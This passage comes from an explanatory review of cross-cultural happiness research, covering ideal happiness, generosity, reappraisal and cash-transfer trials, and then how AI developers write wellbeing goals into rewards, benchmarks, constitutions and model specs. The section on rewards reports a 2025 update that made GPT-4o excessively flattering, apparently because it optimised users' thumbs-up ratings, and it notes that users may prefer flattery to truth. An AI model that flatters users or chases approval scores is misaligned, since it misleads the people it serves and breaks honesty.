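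The study's comparisons within countries are more trustworthy because, as in trials, the groups being compared live with the same modesty norms. On average across the 22 countries, unemployed people scored 6.51 for flourishing and employees 7.20, a gap those norms could not easily produce.

### How satisfied should an ideal person be?

All these rankings treat a higher score as better. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (Krys, Kostoula and colleagues, 2024) examines whether people agree, using two surveys of ideal happiness, one of 7,167 people in 41 countries and the other of 12,819 people in 49. Participants answered the standard five-item life satisfaction questionnaire first for themselves and then as they thought an "ideal or perfect person" would.

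In the larger survey, 97% of people put the ideal at "a little happy" or above, but only about 15% chose the maximum. About a quarter were below the top of the scale but didn't want to be happier. In Germany and Iceland, about 85% said the ideal person would be at least "very happy". In Bhutan, Ghana, Japan, Nigeria and Pakistan, at least 70% chose something lower.

People's ideals tended to be higher in countries that were more Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD). The correlation between a country's average ideal and an index of these five traits was 0.51 after allowing for how satisfied people actually were. Latin Americans, for example, reported high satisfaction with their lives but set a lower ideal than northwestern Europeans.

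Krys and colleagues found that ideals averaged 7.45 in northwestern Europe and 6.51 in the rest of the world on a nine-point scale, a gap of less than one point. They report this gap as d = 1.93 because they divided it by the spread between countries' averages, which is much smaller than the spread between people. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same gap would be d = 0.63, and many Japanese people would have higher ideals than many Germans.

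A bigger problem is that the question asked people to describe a perfect person, not the life they wanted for themselves. Krys and colleagues acknowledge that some may have answered with what a person ought to feel. In Japan, where people place great value on constant self-improvement, a perfect person might be one who is never quite satisfied. A Japanese woman could hold that view and still hope to be very happy herself.

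Country averages can also mislead about individuals. *Scientists identify five key factors linked to happiness across 66 countries* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a later study by a team that included Krys. People who felt close to their neighbourhood tended to be happier, but countries that put more emphasis on local ties tended to be less happy. Similarly, the link between WEIRD countries and high ideals doesn't show that richer or better-educated Ghanaians want more happiness than their neighbours do.

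Even so, officials who ignore people's ideal levels of satisfaction can give odd advice. According to Krys and colleagues, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) told Japan's government to address students' low life satisfaction. The students had scored above the midpoint of the scale but below students elsewhere, and nobody had checked how satisfied Japanese people think a student should be.

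### Which feelings people want

Tsai and colleagues combined the original records of 31,034 people from 124 datasets, collected between 2002 and 2023. Participants had rated their own feelings rather than a perfect person's satisfaction. They reported how much of the time they felt states such as "excited", "calm" and "dull", and how much of the time they would ideally like to feel them.

Because the intercept tests failed, the researchers rescaled each person's ratings by subtracting that person's average and dividing by the spread of their ratings. Everyone then has an average of zero, whether they tend to rate things high or low, so only the pattern of their answers matters. The table shows how far European Americans and people in East Asia differed in the feelings they wanted.

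| Feelings | Who wanted them more | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Excited, enthusiastic, elated | European Americans | 0.32 |
| Calm, peaceful, relaxed | European Americans | 0.15 |
| Hostile, nervous, fearful | East Asians | 0.22 |
| Dull, sleepy, sluggish | East Asians | 0.51 |
| Pleasant feelings minus unpleasant ones | European Americans | 0.48 |

"Wanted more" is relative here. East Asians did not want to be dull or fearful, but they were less set against it.

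In 2006, Tsai and two colleagues argued that Americans prize excitement because their culture encourages them to act on the world, while East Asians prize calm because theirs encourages them to adjust to it. The difference in excitement has lasted, but in the combined data European Americans wanted calm slightly more than East Asians did, contrary to the theory. Their wish for calm has also grown over the past two decades, so an account of what people in a culture want may need revising within a generation.

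The groups differed less in how they felt than in how they wanted to feel. For pleasant feelings minus unpleasant ones, European Americans and East Asians differed by 0.48 in what they wanted and 0.13 in what they felt. A trial that measured only people's feelings would miss most of the variation in what they want.

The study covers much less of the world than one would expect from its size. Most participants were students. About 56% lived in the United States or Canada, and a quarter lived in East Asia. Only 208 came from Africa, all of them from Ghana.

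### Fear of happiness, and happiness shared with others

Mohsen Joshanloo and Dan Weijers, whose work Krys and colleagues summarise, describe four beliefs that make some people wary of happiness: that it invites misfortune, that it makes someone a worse person, that being happy harms oneself and others, and that pursuing happiness harms others. Joshanloo and colleagues surveyed people in 14 countries and found such beliefs more common in collectivist countries than in individualist ones.

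These beliefs can affect what people say as well as what they want. Kennon Sheldon and colleagues found that Russians were more likely than Americans to hide their happiness from strangers. Hiding it was associated with lower wellbeing among Americans but not among Russians. Because interviewers are usually strangers, a happy Russian might understate their happiness out of habit.

People can be wary of happiness and still value it. A man who fears that celebrating his son's exam results will bring bad luck may want happiness as much as anyone. The belief that happiness makes people selfish is harder to reconcile with valuing it, because it sets happiness against being good, but it is still a belief about the effects of happiness rather than its worth.

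Other people may mean something different by happiness. Hidefumi Hitokoto and Yukiko Uchida developed a measure of interdependent happiness, which consists of harmony with other people, an ordinary life much like everyone else's, and quiet freedom from worry. A retired woman who gets on well with her neighbours, lives much as they do and worries little would score high, even if she seldom felt joyful or proud of her life. In Hitokoto's fieldwork, one Japanese adult asked about being happy replied, "I never thought about such a thing in my whole life."

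An exercise could improve interdependent happiness without changing life satisfaction, or the reverse. For example, writing to an aunt about an old kindness might bring a family closer without making the writer more satisfied with their own life. Almost none of the trials would have detected this, since they mostly measured personal feelings and satisfaction. Krys and colleagues had data only on ideal life satisfaction, so nobody knows whether people in Japan or Ghana would set a higher ideal for interdependent happiness than Germans would.

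### How much could response styles explain?

A response style is a habit of using rating scales in a particular way whatever the question, such as choosing extreme answers or staying near the middle. Such habits may have affected the results of the Global Flourishing Study. Indonesia, Mexico and the Philippines took the top three places for flourishing, with finances excluded, and took them in the same order for gratitude. Japan came last for both. Grateful people may flourish more, but the same pattern would appear if Indonesians tended to give high numbers and Japanese respondents low ones.

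That habit can't explain why Indonesia's average is 2.54 points above Japan's for flourishing without finances but 0.51 points below it on the ladder. If Indonesians added a fixed number of points to every answer, compared with Japanese people, both comparisons would be off by the same amount and would still differ by 2.54 + 0.51 = 3.05 points. Most of that gap must come from what the questions ask or from other differences between the surveys.

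Helliwell and colleagues recall that in 2018 the World Happiness Report ranked countries separately by the answers of native-born and foreign-born residents, and the two rankings were essentially the same. If national scores mainly reflected habits learned in childhood, immigrants to Finland, for example, would answer much as people do in the countries they left. Immigrants did keep some trace of their home country's scores, and people may also choose to move to countries that suit them, but the result still suggests that ladder scores depend heavily on the conditions in which people live.

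Some findings on what people want are stronger than others. Krys and colleagues point out that extreme answers are more common in less developed countries. Because most ideals were above the midpoint, this habit should have raised those countries' averages, yet northwestern Europe still had the highest. But a preference for middling answers could lower the Japanese figure. Habits that affect answers about both ideal and actual satisfaction would also strengthen the correlation between countries' averages on the two, which was 0.83 in the larger survey. Krys and colleagues adjusted for actual satisfaction, which should remove some of this distortion but perhaps not all.

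Response styles are less likely to explain the findings of Tsai and colleagues. Their rescaling removes the effect of any general habit of answering high, low or near the middle, and the raw and rescaled scores showed similar patterns. Rescaling can't correct a poor translation of a single word, such as "elated", but each scale combines several words, which limits the effect of any one of them. Response styles are therefore a good reason to distrust small gaps between countries' averages, but a much weaker reason to doubt that Americans and East Asians want somewhat different feelings.

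### Do people who want less happiness disagree about whether it is good?

Nearly everyone in these studies wanted to be happy. Only 3% of people in the larger survey by Krys and colleagues set the ideal below "a little happy". In every group that Tsai and colleagues compared, people wanted more pleasant feelings and fewer unpleasant ones than they had. People can differ on how much happiness is ideal and still agree that happiness is good.

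On the rescaled measure of pleasant minus unpleasant feelings, people in East Asia scored 0.59 for how they felt and 1.59 for how they wanted to feel, while European Americans scored 0.72 and 1.83. Both groups wanted to feel about one point better than they did, and their ideals differed by only 0.24. An exercise that made people slightly happier would, on average, move both groups towards what they want. The benefits in the gratitude and mindfulness trials are far too small to carry most people past their ideal.

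Differences in how much happiness people want matter more when the goal is to maximize happiness. Germans and Ghanaians can share the goal of relieving a depressed person's misery. But an AI system that treats every extra point of satisfaction as an improvement follows an ideal that only about 15% of people chose.

Cultural differences also matter when happiness competes with other goods. Krys and colleagues argue that happiness is one part of a good life, alongside meaning, harmony and spirituality, and that cultures give these different weights. They report that about half of the variation in how important people consider religion lies between cultures rather than within them. They also cite a study in which people in happier countries tended to report somewhat less meaning in life (r = −0.33). Philosophers disagree about whether happiness is what makes a life go well, and even people who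 agree that it is good can differ over what to give up for it.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to take a job abroad that would make her happier but leave her elderly parents on their own. Her brother and her best friend may both want her to be happy but give her opposite advice, because her brother puts the family's harmony first and her friend puts her happiness first. A chatbot designed to maximise its users' life satisfaction would side with the friend.

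## Effects that have held up in many countries

Some effects have held up across countries better than those of gratitude lists and school mindfulness lessons. Researchers have found that rethinking a bad situation improves mood in dozens of countries. Spending money on others and receiving money when poor have also improved wellbeing in experiments, though in fewer places. People around the world who have someone to rely on tend to rate their lives higher, but most of the evidence for that comes from surveys.

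### Spending money on other people

*Prosocial Spending and Well-Being* (Aknin, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2013) examines whether generosity makes people happier everywhere. It begins with a Gallup survey of 234,917 people in 136 countries, in which people who had given to charity in the past month tended to rate their lives higher than non-donors with similar incomes, education and access to food. The link was positive in 120 countries, compared with about 68 expected by chance. It was statistically significant in only about 71, but many national samples were too small to detect it. Among the 23 countries with at least 1,900 respondents, it was positive and significant in 20.

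On average, donors rated their lives 0.27 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. In the same model, each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of income was associated with a 0.41-point rise, so a non-donor would need e^(0.27 ÷ 0.41) ≈ 1.93 times the income to match a donor's rating. Happy people may give more, and a survey like this can't rule that out, so the result doesn't show that giving to charity does as much for people as doubling their income.

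Aknin and colleagues therefore ran experiments in four countries.

| Countries | People | Task | Effect on mood or general happiness | Effect on life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada and Uganda | 820 | Recall spending money on someone else or on oneself | Happier by 0.40 standard deviations in Canada and 0.14 in Uganda | Not measured |
| India | 101 | The same, plus a group that recalled nothing | Better mood, but no clear change in general happiness | None found |
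| Canada and South Africa | 207 | Buy a bag of treats for a sick child or for oneself | Better mood by 0.56 standard deviations in Canada and 0.44 in South Africa | None found |

The last of these experiments is the most convincing because it rules out thanks or admiration as the reason people felt better after giving. Students received a small voucher and could either buy treats with it or collect cash two weeks later. Those buying for a child in hospital never met the child, and neither the experimenters nor the other students knew who had been generous.

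Generosity took different forms in Uganda and Canada. About 15% of the Ugandans who recalled spending on someone else described responding to something bad that had happened, and 9% had paid for medical care. None of the Canadians described either. Aknin and colleagues call the benefit of giving a "functional universal", meaning that it can appear in every culture but may vary in strength and form. This idea is useful for writing general principles, because "help people to be generous" might suit both Kampala and Vancouver even if a more specific principle, such as "buy a friend lunch", suits only one of them.

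Later studies found much stronger evidence that people become happier when they spend money on others than when they recall having done so. *Does spending money on others promote happiness?* (2020) was a preregistered replication. Among 712 students, those who bought something for a stranger in need were happier straight afterwards than those who bought something for themselves. But among 1,950 adults who only recalled a purchase, those who remembered spending on someone else were no happier than those who remembered spending on themselves. When another 5,199 people were given a more engaging recall task, remembering spending on others made them slightly happier.

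The Ugandan and Indian experiments both relied on memories, which weakens the case that the benefit is universal. Of the 2013 experiments outside Canada, only the South African one involved real purchases, and it had 121 students. In *A narrative review of the consistency, rigor and generalizability of experiments*, Proulx, Castaneto and colleagues found that only 19% of experiments on helping others and happiness had used samples from outside WEIRD societies. Most of those were too small and their results were mixed, although spending on others had the most consistent support. The evidence from 136 countries comes from a survey, not from experiments in each country.

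Even in North America, the results are not uniformly positive. In *Prosocial spending encourages happiness* (2022), Kim, Adams and colleagues repeated the original 2008 experiment with 133 people instead of 46. They found no significant benefit using the original analysis, but they did find one using a more direct measure of happiness. *The Emotional Rewards of Prosocial Spending Are Robust and Replicable* (2022), a review of all 15 published preregistered experiments, acknowledges that the evidence looks "somewhat mixed" but argues that the benefit is reliable in large samples.

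### When giving helps

According to the same review, giving is more likely to make people happy when they have some choice about it and can see what difference it makes. *Caring and sharing*, a chapter of the 2025 World Happiness Report, adds a third condition, a caring connection between the people involved. The hospital experiment suggests that this connection doesn't require a personal relationship, since the students knew only that the treats would go to a sick child.

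An experiment with much larger sums suggests that publicity can reduce the pleasure of giving. *How spending decisions shape happiness in everyday life* (Stenlund, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied 200 people in seven countries who each received $10,000 to spend within three months. Half were randomly assigned to tell family, friends and Twitter followers how they spent it, and half to keep it as private as they could. Gifts and donations were among the purchases that made people happiest, but they brought less happiness in the public group, possibly because people feel less free to choose when others are watching.

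A schedule of good deeds might cause a similar problem. In *Using prosocial behavior to safeguard mental health and foster emotional well-being*, Miles, Andiappan and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,234 Americans and Canadians and asked some of them to do kind acts three times a week for three weeks. Afterward, this group was no happier, and no less anxious or depressed, than people who did nice things for themselves or did neutral activities. The trial was large enough to detect a modest benefit. Kindness did seem to reduce anxiety a little in an unplanned analysis that took into account whether people had followed the instructions. A chatbot that reminds its user to do three kind things this week is closer to this trial than to the hospital experiment.

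### Rethinking a bad situation

Reappraisal means changing how you think about a situation to change how you feel about it. It has the best multi-country evidence of any brief exercise discussed so far. Wang and colleagues tested it on 21,644 people in 87 countries and regions between May and October 2020 (*A multi-country test of brief reappraisal interventions on emotions*, 2021).

Participants looked at news photographs of the COVID-19 pandemic, such as an exhausted doctor. One group practised interpreting the situation differently, for example by remembering that scientists were working on a vaccine. Another practised looking for something good in it, such as people finding new ways to stay in touch. An active control group reflected on their thoughts and feelings, and a passive one responded as they naturally would. Everyone then rated their feelings about ten more photographs, their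 current mood and their feelings about the pandemic.

Both kinds of reappraisal worked about equally well. The table combines them and compares them with the two control groups. Its last column gives a rough prediction interval for a new country, calculated the same way as the one for gratitude. A positive number always means an improvement.

| Outcome | Effect size (d) | Average improvement on a five-point scale | Expected range in a new country |
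|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings about the photographs | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.39 to 1.04 |
| Negative feelings about the photographs | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.26 to 0.77 |
| Positive current mood | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.30 |
| Negative current mood | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.06 to 0.31 |
| Positive feelings about the pandemic | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.40 |
| Negative feelings about the pandemic | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.40 |

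All six ranges lie above zero. Of the 37 countries with more than 200 participants, 33 showed a significant reduction in negative feelings about the photographs, and none showed a significant increase. In the 34-country gratitude study, only the effect on positive affect had a range entirely above zero.

People might have reported feeling better because they guessed they were supposed to. The researchers tried to limit this by telling the active control group that reflecting on feelings could help too. But they also gave that group some bleak examples, such as the thought that a loved one might fall ill when there were no ventilators left. This could have exaggerated the benefit of reappraisal, much as hassles lists exaggerated the benefit of gratitude. The passive group read no such examples and felt almost as bad about the photographs as the active group did, so the bleak examples can't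 explain most of the difference. Wang and colleagues accept that they can't fully rule out the effect of expectations.

People in more individualist countries benefited more on two of the six outcomes, and women benefited more than men on four. Participants were mostly young people with internet access. The researchers measured only immediate effects, so we don't know from this study whether people who learned to rethink a photograph felt any better days later or became more satisfied with life.

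### Money for people in poverty

Cash has a longer-lasting effect. *Paying for Happiness* (Kilburn, Handa and colleagues, 2018) studied a government programme in Malawi that gives unconditional cash to extremely poor households with few members able to work, using a sample of 3,365 households. After a first survey, half of the village clusters were randomly selected to receive the payments. Seventeen months later, after a year's worth of payments, the people caring for children in the households that received them were more satisfied with their lives and more likely to believe in a better future.

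The researchers checked whether higher spending, more secure food supplies, greater resilience or more hope explained the gain, but none did on its own. Money may help in several small ways at once, or it may bring something they didn't measure, such as fewer arguments at home.

The $10,000 experiment covered seven countries, including Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, and compared recipients with 100 people who got nothing. After three months, recipients' subjective wellbeing had risen by 0.44 points more than the control group's, on a scale combining its three parts. But 85% of recipients had a university degree and all of them used Twitter, so this was not really a test of relief for the very poor.

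Recipients in poorer countries got more happiness from paying off debts and from spending on housing, while those in richer countries got more from gifts and from paying to save time. Stenlund and colleagues call all their findings about types of purchase exploratory, and purchases were not randomly assigned. Still, the pattern makes sense, since clearing a debt may matter more to someone in Nairobi who can't borrow cheaply than to someone in Toronto with a low-interest mortgage.

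It is harder to say whether poor people gain more than rich people from the same amount of money. In *Inequality, well-being, and the problem of the unknown reporting function*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) praise an earlier analysis of the $10,000 experiment as close to an ideal test of whether moving money from rich people to poor people increases happiness. But, as their title suggests, nobody knows whether rich and poor people turn feelings into scores in the same way. This casts little doubt on the finding that cash helped.

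### Having people to rely on

*Caring and sharing* compares national averages from 155 countries between 2005 and 2024. Countries where more people have someone to count on in times of trouble have higher life evaluations, more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. If two countries have the same levels of income, health, freedom, generosity and corruption, but 10 percentage points more people in one have someone to count on, the model predicts that country's life evaluation to be about 0.27 points higher. GDP per person would have to be about 2.3 times as high to produce the same predicted difference through income alone.

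This correlation between countries doesn't show what would happen if a lonely person made a friend. Cheerful people may find it easier to make friends, and countries with strong families may differ in many other ways. The experiments on sociability in Folk and Dunn's reviews are better evidence of causation, but they tested things like chatting to a stranger, which is very different from having someone who would drive you to hospital.

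Research on gratitude shows that a trait can be linked to happiness almost everywhere even though exercises meant to encourage it work only in some places. *Gratitude and Wellbeing* combines surveys and daily diaries from 220,314 people in 67 countries. Grateful people tended to have higher wellbeing whatever their age, gender or education, although the strength of the link varied with national income and collectivism. Yet gratitude exercises hardly improved mood in Norway or Japan.

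### How much psychological effects usually vary

*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) tested whether results in psychology more broadly depend on where the participants live. It repeated 28 experiments with about 15,000 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Only 15 of the 28 effects were statistically significant when repeated, and the median effect size fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications.

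Effects that failed overall were generally weak everywhere, rather than strong in some places and absent in others. Only one of the 28 effects had a spread between samples above 0.20, and eight had a spread of about 0.10. Effects also differed little between WEIRD and less WEIRD samples in exploratory comparisons. Culture is therefore usually a poor explanation for a failed replication, at least for the short tasks on judgement and behaviour that made up most of this project.

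*The Psychological Science Accelerator's COVID-19 rapid-response dataset* summarises a large experiment on health messages by the same researchers as the reappraisal study. Messages about what people could lose by ignoring health advice made them more anxious than messages about what they could gain by following it, but didn't noticeably change whether they intended to follow it. Most of these results were fairly consistent across 84 countries.

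The effect of gratitude has a between-country spread of 0.10 to 0.19, which makes it one of the more variable effects when compared with those in *Many Labs 2*. This is a good reason to take national differences in gratitude seriously, but not to assume that every wellbeing intervention varies as much. The effects of reappraisal also varied, but their averages were large enough relative to that variation to stay positive almost everywhere.

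### What the lasting effects may have in common

One possible explanation is that brief exercises can change people's moods almost anywhere, but people judge their whole life differently only when something in it changes. Buying treats for a sick child improved students' moods but did not change their life satisfaction. Gratitude exercises also had their largest effect on positive mood. The payments in Malawi, which met a serious material need for at least a year, raised life satisfaction. Having people to rely on is also a lasting feature of someone's life.

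This is only a hypothesis, and the pattern could have other explanations. Exercises may affect life satisfaction too weakly for small experiments to detect. The experiment with treats had about 100 people in each group, which gave it roughly a 13% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12, the average effect of gratitude on life satisfaction. The reappraisal study didn't measure life satisfaction. The evidence on relationships is mostly correlational, so they may matter less than the surveys suggest.

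A better test would compare exercises, cash and help with building friendships in the same countries, and follow people for months. The Global Happiness Megastudy, a project to test several categories of happiness intervention internationally, may provide part of that comparison. Its researchers don't appear to have published results yet.

If the hypothesis is right, the help a chatbot can give most easily is also the least likely to improve someone's life in the long run. Within seconds, a chatbot can suggest a new way of looking at a bad day. It can't pay a family's rent, though it might help them apply for a benefit they didn't know they could claim.

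## How AI developers write human goods into their systems

A chatbot's reply to a user who describes a bad day depends partly on what its developer has decided is good for people. Developers can build that decision into a system as a reward, which is a number that training increases. They can also write it into a benchmark and adjust the system until its score improves, or put it in a constitution and train the system on that. In their published principles, Anthropic and OpenAI commit to goods such as long-term flourishing and the ability to choose for oneself, which are much broader than gratitude or mindfulness. A failed trial can't easily refute commitments this broad, but they leave much of the detail to the model.

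### Rewards

Many chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has four steps:

1. The chatbot writes several replies to the same message.
2. People compare the replies and pick the better one.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each reply a score.
4. They adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

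The usual formula for the third step is:

probability that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose a user has had a bad day, and 60% of raters prefer a reply that recommends a gratitude list to one that asks what happened. The gratitude reply then scores higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41. In theory, training multiplies the odds of the gratitude reply by e^(0.41 ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The table shows the result for a chatbot that was equally likely to give either reply before training.

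| Penalty (β) | Share of users who get the gratitude reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

Real training seldom reaches this theoretical end point. But with a weak penalty, a preference held by three in five raters can become the advice that nearly everyone gets, without anyone deciding that gratitude is good for everyone.

People's preferences may also differ from what is good for them. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) point out that users may prefer flattery over truth, or a quick answer over real understanding. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, which *SpecEval* (2025) cites as a breach of OpenAI's written rules. OpenAI later said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

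A developer could reward wellbeing more directly by asking users how they feel after each conversation, but that rating would be the same weak proxy that most of the gratitude trials relied on.

### Benchmarks

Benchmark designers choose what to measure, write test questions, collect a model's replies and grade them. The score affects a system only when a developer uses it to choose between versions of a model, adds training examples where the model did badly, or turns the grade into a reward.

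In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025), Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark. It has 1,229 questions and seven dimensions:

- character and virtue
- close social relationships
- happiness and life satisfaction
- meaning and purpose
- mental and physical health
- financial and material stability
- faith and spirituality

The first six closely match the areas of life that the Global Flourishing Study covers. Other language models grade the replies. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven scores (the seventh root of their product), so a low score on any one dimension lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. The table compares two imaginary models.

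| | Score on each of the first six dimensions | Faith and spirituality | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 20 | 71.4 | 65.6 |
| Model B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Model A scores higher on the ordinary average and Model B on the geometric mean. Choosing between the two measures means deciding whether good advice about health and friendship can make up for poor advice about faith. It probably can for an atheist in Stockholm, but perhaps not for a devout Muslim in Jakarta, and the benchmark uses the same formula for both.

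Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models, and the best scored 72 out of 100. The models did worst on faith, character and meaning. Newer models may well do better, but a higher score would show only that the grading models rated the replies higher. A single reply doesn't show whether the person who received it was better off. Laukkonen and colleagues criticize benchmarks of this kind for mostly using single questions, and they want studies that follow users over time.

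### Constitutions

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers described Constitutional AI, the original method of training a model on written principles. The model drafts a reply, criticises it in light of one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten replies. A model then compares pairs of replies and picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices replace some of the human raters' choices in training a reward model, so the reward also comes to depend on how a model reads the principles.

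The wording of a principle determines how much the model's training text matters. "Encourage users to practise gratitude" would specify exactly what to add to a draft. With "help users flourish", the model would have to work out what flourishing involves, and would probably rely on what it had learned from human writing, which includes careful reviews of happiness research but also two decades of articles recommending gratitude lists.

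Anthropic's *Claude’s constitution* explains that the company uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude, its AI model, to reason with human concepts by default.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's constitution for Claude dates from January 2026 and runs to about eighty pages. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. It wants Claude to respect people's choices, including choices Claude wouldn't make. Anthropic considers a person's reliance on Claude acceptable if, on reflection, the person would approve of it.

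All of this is very general, but one passage is more specific. Anthropic tells Claude to draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a good presence in someone's life, so that Claude doesn't impose its own idea of what is good for each person. According to Anthropic's description of that wisdom, flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation are harmful, moralising is disrespectful, and honesty, encouraging real connection and supporting someone's growth are signs of care.

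The passage's most definite claim about what makes a life go well is that people need real connection with others. It recommends no gratitude exercises or mindfulness courses. Connection is among the better supported goods discussed so far, though the evidence is mostly correlational. Anthropic says it bases the claim on shared human wisdom rather than any trial, so a failed replication would give it little reason to change the text.

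General principles can also conflict. The woman choosing between a job abroad and her elderly parents may have to weigh growth against connection, and the constitution has no rule that settles her question. But Anthropic asks Claude to help people on their own terms, to avoid flattening the world's diversity, and to act where possible in ways that people from many traditions could accept. This suggests that Claude should help her think about both and leave the decision to her.

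### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the document now has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

Flourishing is not one of the five core values in OpenAI's updated Model Spec. The closest are agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose, and act for themselves". Care means paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. These values mostly concern how a model should treat people and leave open what those people should want.

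OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, but *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company doesn't want its models to pursue that benefit as a goal of their own. The company also wants replies to benefit the user, not to maximise time spent on the site.

The Spec is more specific about paternalism. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about an angry email. A model may point out that the user could regret sending it and help them reconsider, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. In OpenAI's words, a model that privately decides what someone really wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse".

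The same approach would work for wellbeing advice. If a user wanted to spend a spare half-hour writing a gratitude list, the model could mention that the average effect on life satisfaction is small and then help with the list.

Earlier versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* contained more definite ideas about what is good for people. A section on real-world ties in the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) discouraged replies that might isolate users or make them emotionally dependent on the assistant. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update in August 2026 clarified how models should relate to teenagers. Mowshowitz reports that in October 2026 OpenAI removed whole sections on "love humanity" and "be curious", treating them as style guidance. He thinks this was a mistake, because loving humanity is not a matter of style.

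Mowshowitz also sees a widening contrast between OpenAI, which relies on principles and rules of action, and Anthropic, which stresses character and virtue. He adds that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when two values really conflict.

Even a commitment to agency favours some ways of life over others. Laukkonen and colleagues note that some cultures explicitly reject individual agency, though it looks uncontroversial to others. A 25-year-old who wants his parents to choose his career might find a chatbot's steady encouragement to decide for himself unhelpful, or even insulting. The Spec allows a better reply, since letting his parents decide can be his own choice and the model is supposed to follow relevant social norms. But the model can give that reply only if it identifies what he wants and which norms are relevant in his family.

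### Positive psychology as a model for AI

*Positive Alignment*, a proposal for writing human goods into AI, takes positive psychology as its example. Laukkonen and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, but they write for themselves and not for their employers. They think alignment, the work of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, is now where psychology was before 2000, because most alignment research so far has been "negative", meaning it tries to stop systems from doing harm.

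Proponents of positive alignment compare a system's behaviour to movement through a landscape. Safety training puts barriers around the bad valleys, such as manipulation and flattery, but the system can settle anywhere else, including places where it is harmless but not very useful. Positive alignment would add good valleys for it to settle into. Proponents hope that a positive aim would also make the system less prone to flattery, so that developers wouldn't have to deal with each new fault after it had already hurt someone.

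Laukkonen and colleagues define the aim in two parts. The system must stay safe and cooperative, and it must actively support flourishing in a way that allows for different values, fits the context, spreads control among many institutions, and is "user-authored", meaning that people choose what the system should help them become. A man who gambles late at night might ask a chatbot to remind him of his savings goal whenever he mentions betting. Another user might want a system that only follows instructions. Laukkonen and colleagues would allow both, and object only when a company sets the long-term goal on the user's behalf.

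They also decline to choose between the main philosophical theories of a good life, which identify it with happiness, with getting what one wants, with a list of objective goods such as friendship, or with developing one's abilities and virtues. They expect these to support each other. Someone who becomes more patient, for example, may keep more friends and be happier for it. They name some values that recur in many cultures and that organisations could build on, though they concede that not everyone accepts even these: safety, relationships, agency, making sense of one's life, and belonging to a moral community.

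Much of the paper is about methods. The table summarises its main suggestions for each stage of building a system.

| Stage | Suggestion |
|---|---|
| Setting goals | Write flourishing into the tests before training begins |
| Choosing data | Add considerate conversation and ethical writing from many cultures, as well as removing toxic text |
| Early training | Give that material more weight, because values may take shape before later training begins |
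| Later training | Reward traits such as honesty separately, and teach models when to disagree, defer or step back |
| Memory | Keep track of a user's long-term projects and considered values, and put them ahead of impulses |
| After release | Let communities adapt the system, and keep checking what it does |

Laukkonen and colleagues argue that a few companies could perhaps manage safety centrally, but not flourishing, because knowledge of what makes a good life is local and scattered. They imagine a market in which a parent buys a homeschooling package for a chatbot from an educational charity. They also imagine citizens' assemblies writing principles for their own communities, with any group that disagreed free to leave and adapt a copy of those principles for itself.

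### Does the proposal deal with the replication record?

*Positive Alignment* credits positive psychology with theories and measures of wellbeing and with ways of raising it above normal levels. It never mentions the failed replications or the much smaller effect estimates that followed, and remarks only in general terms that scientific understanding of wellbeing continues to develop.

This matters most where Laukkonen and colleagues rely on the field's results. They write that positive psychology can reduce psychiatric symptoms and make them less likely to develop, and they hope that positive alignment will have similar benefits for AI. At least two of the three works they cite concern people who already have psychosis, so the citations give little support to the claim about prevention. In White and colleagues' corrected analyses, positive psychology exercises had close to zero effect on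 depression.

They could reply, largely correctly, that they borrow positive psychology's ambition but not its exercises. They don't ask chatbots to recommend gratitude lists, and by mindfulness and compassion they mean traits an AI system might have. They also warn against treating any single measure as the goal, and they want models to admit uncertainty. A designer who followed that advice would be less likely to turn one promising study into a rule for everybody.

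People who choose their own goals may still not know what will achieve them. Suppose a town's parents agree, after a fair debate, that their children should become calmer, and they choose a mindfulness module. The children may still gain nothing, as in the MYRIAD schools, because the parents agreed on a goal without establishing that ten lessons would achieve it. Letting users choose gives them some protection, since someone who picked an exercise can drop it. But people are poor judges of why they feel better, as the placebo groups in the happiness trials showed.

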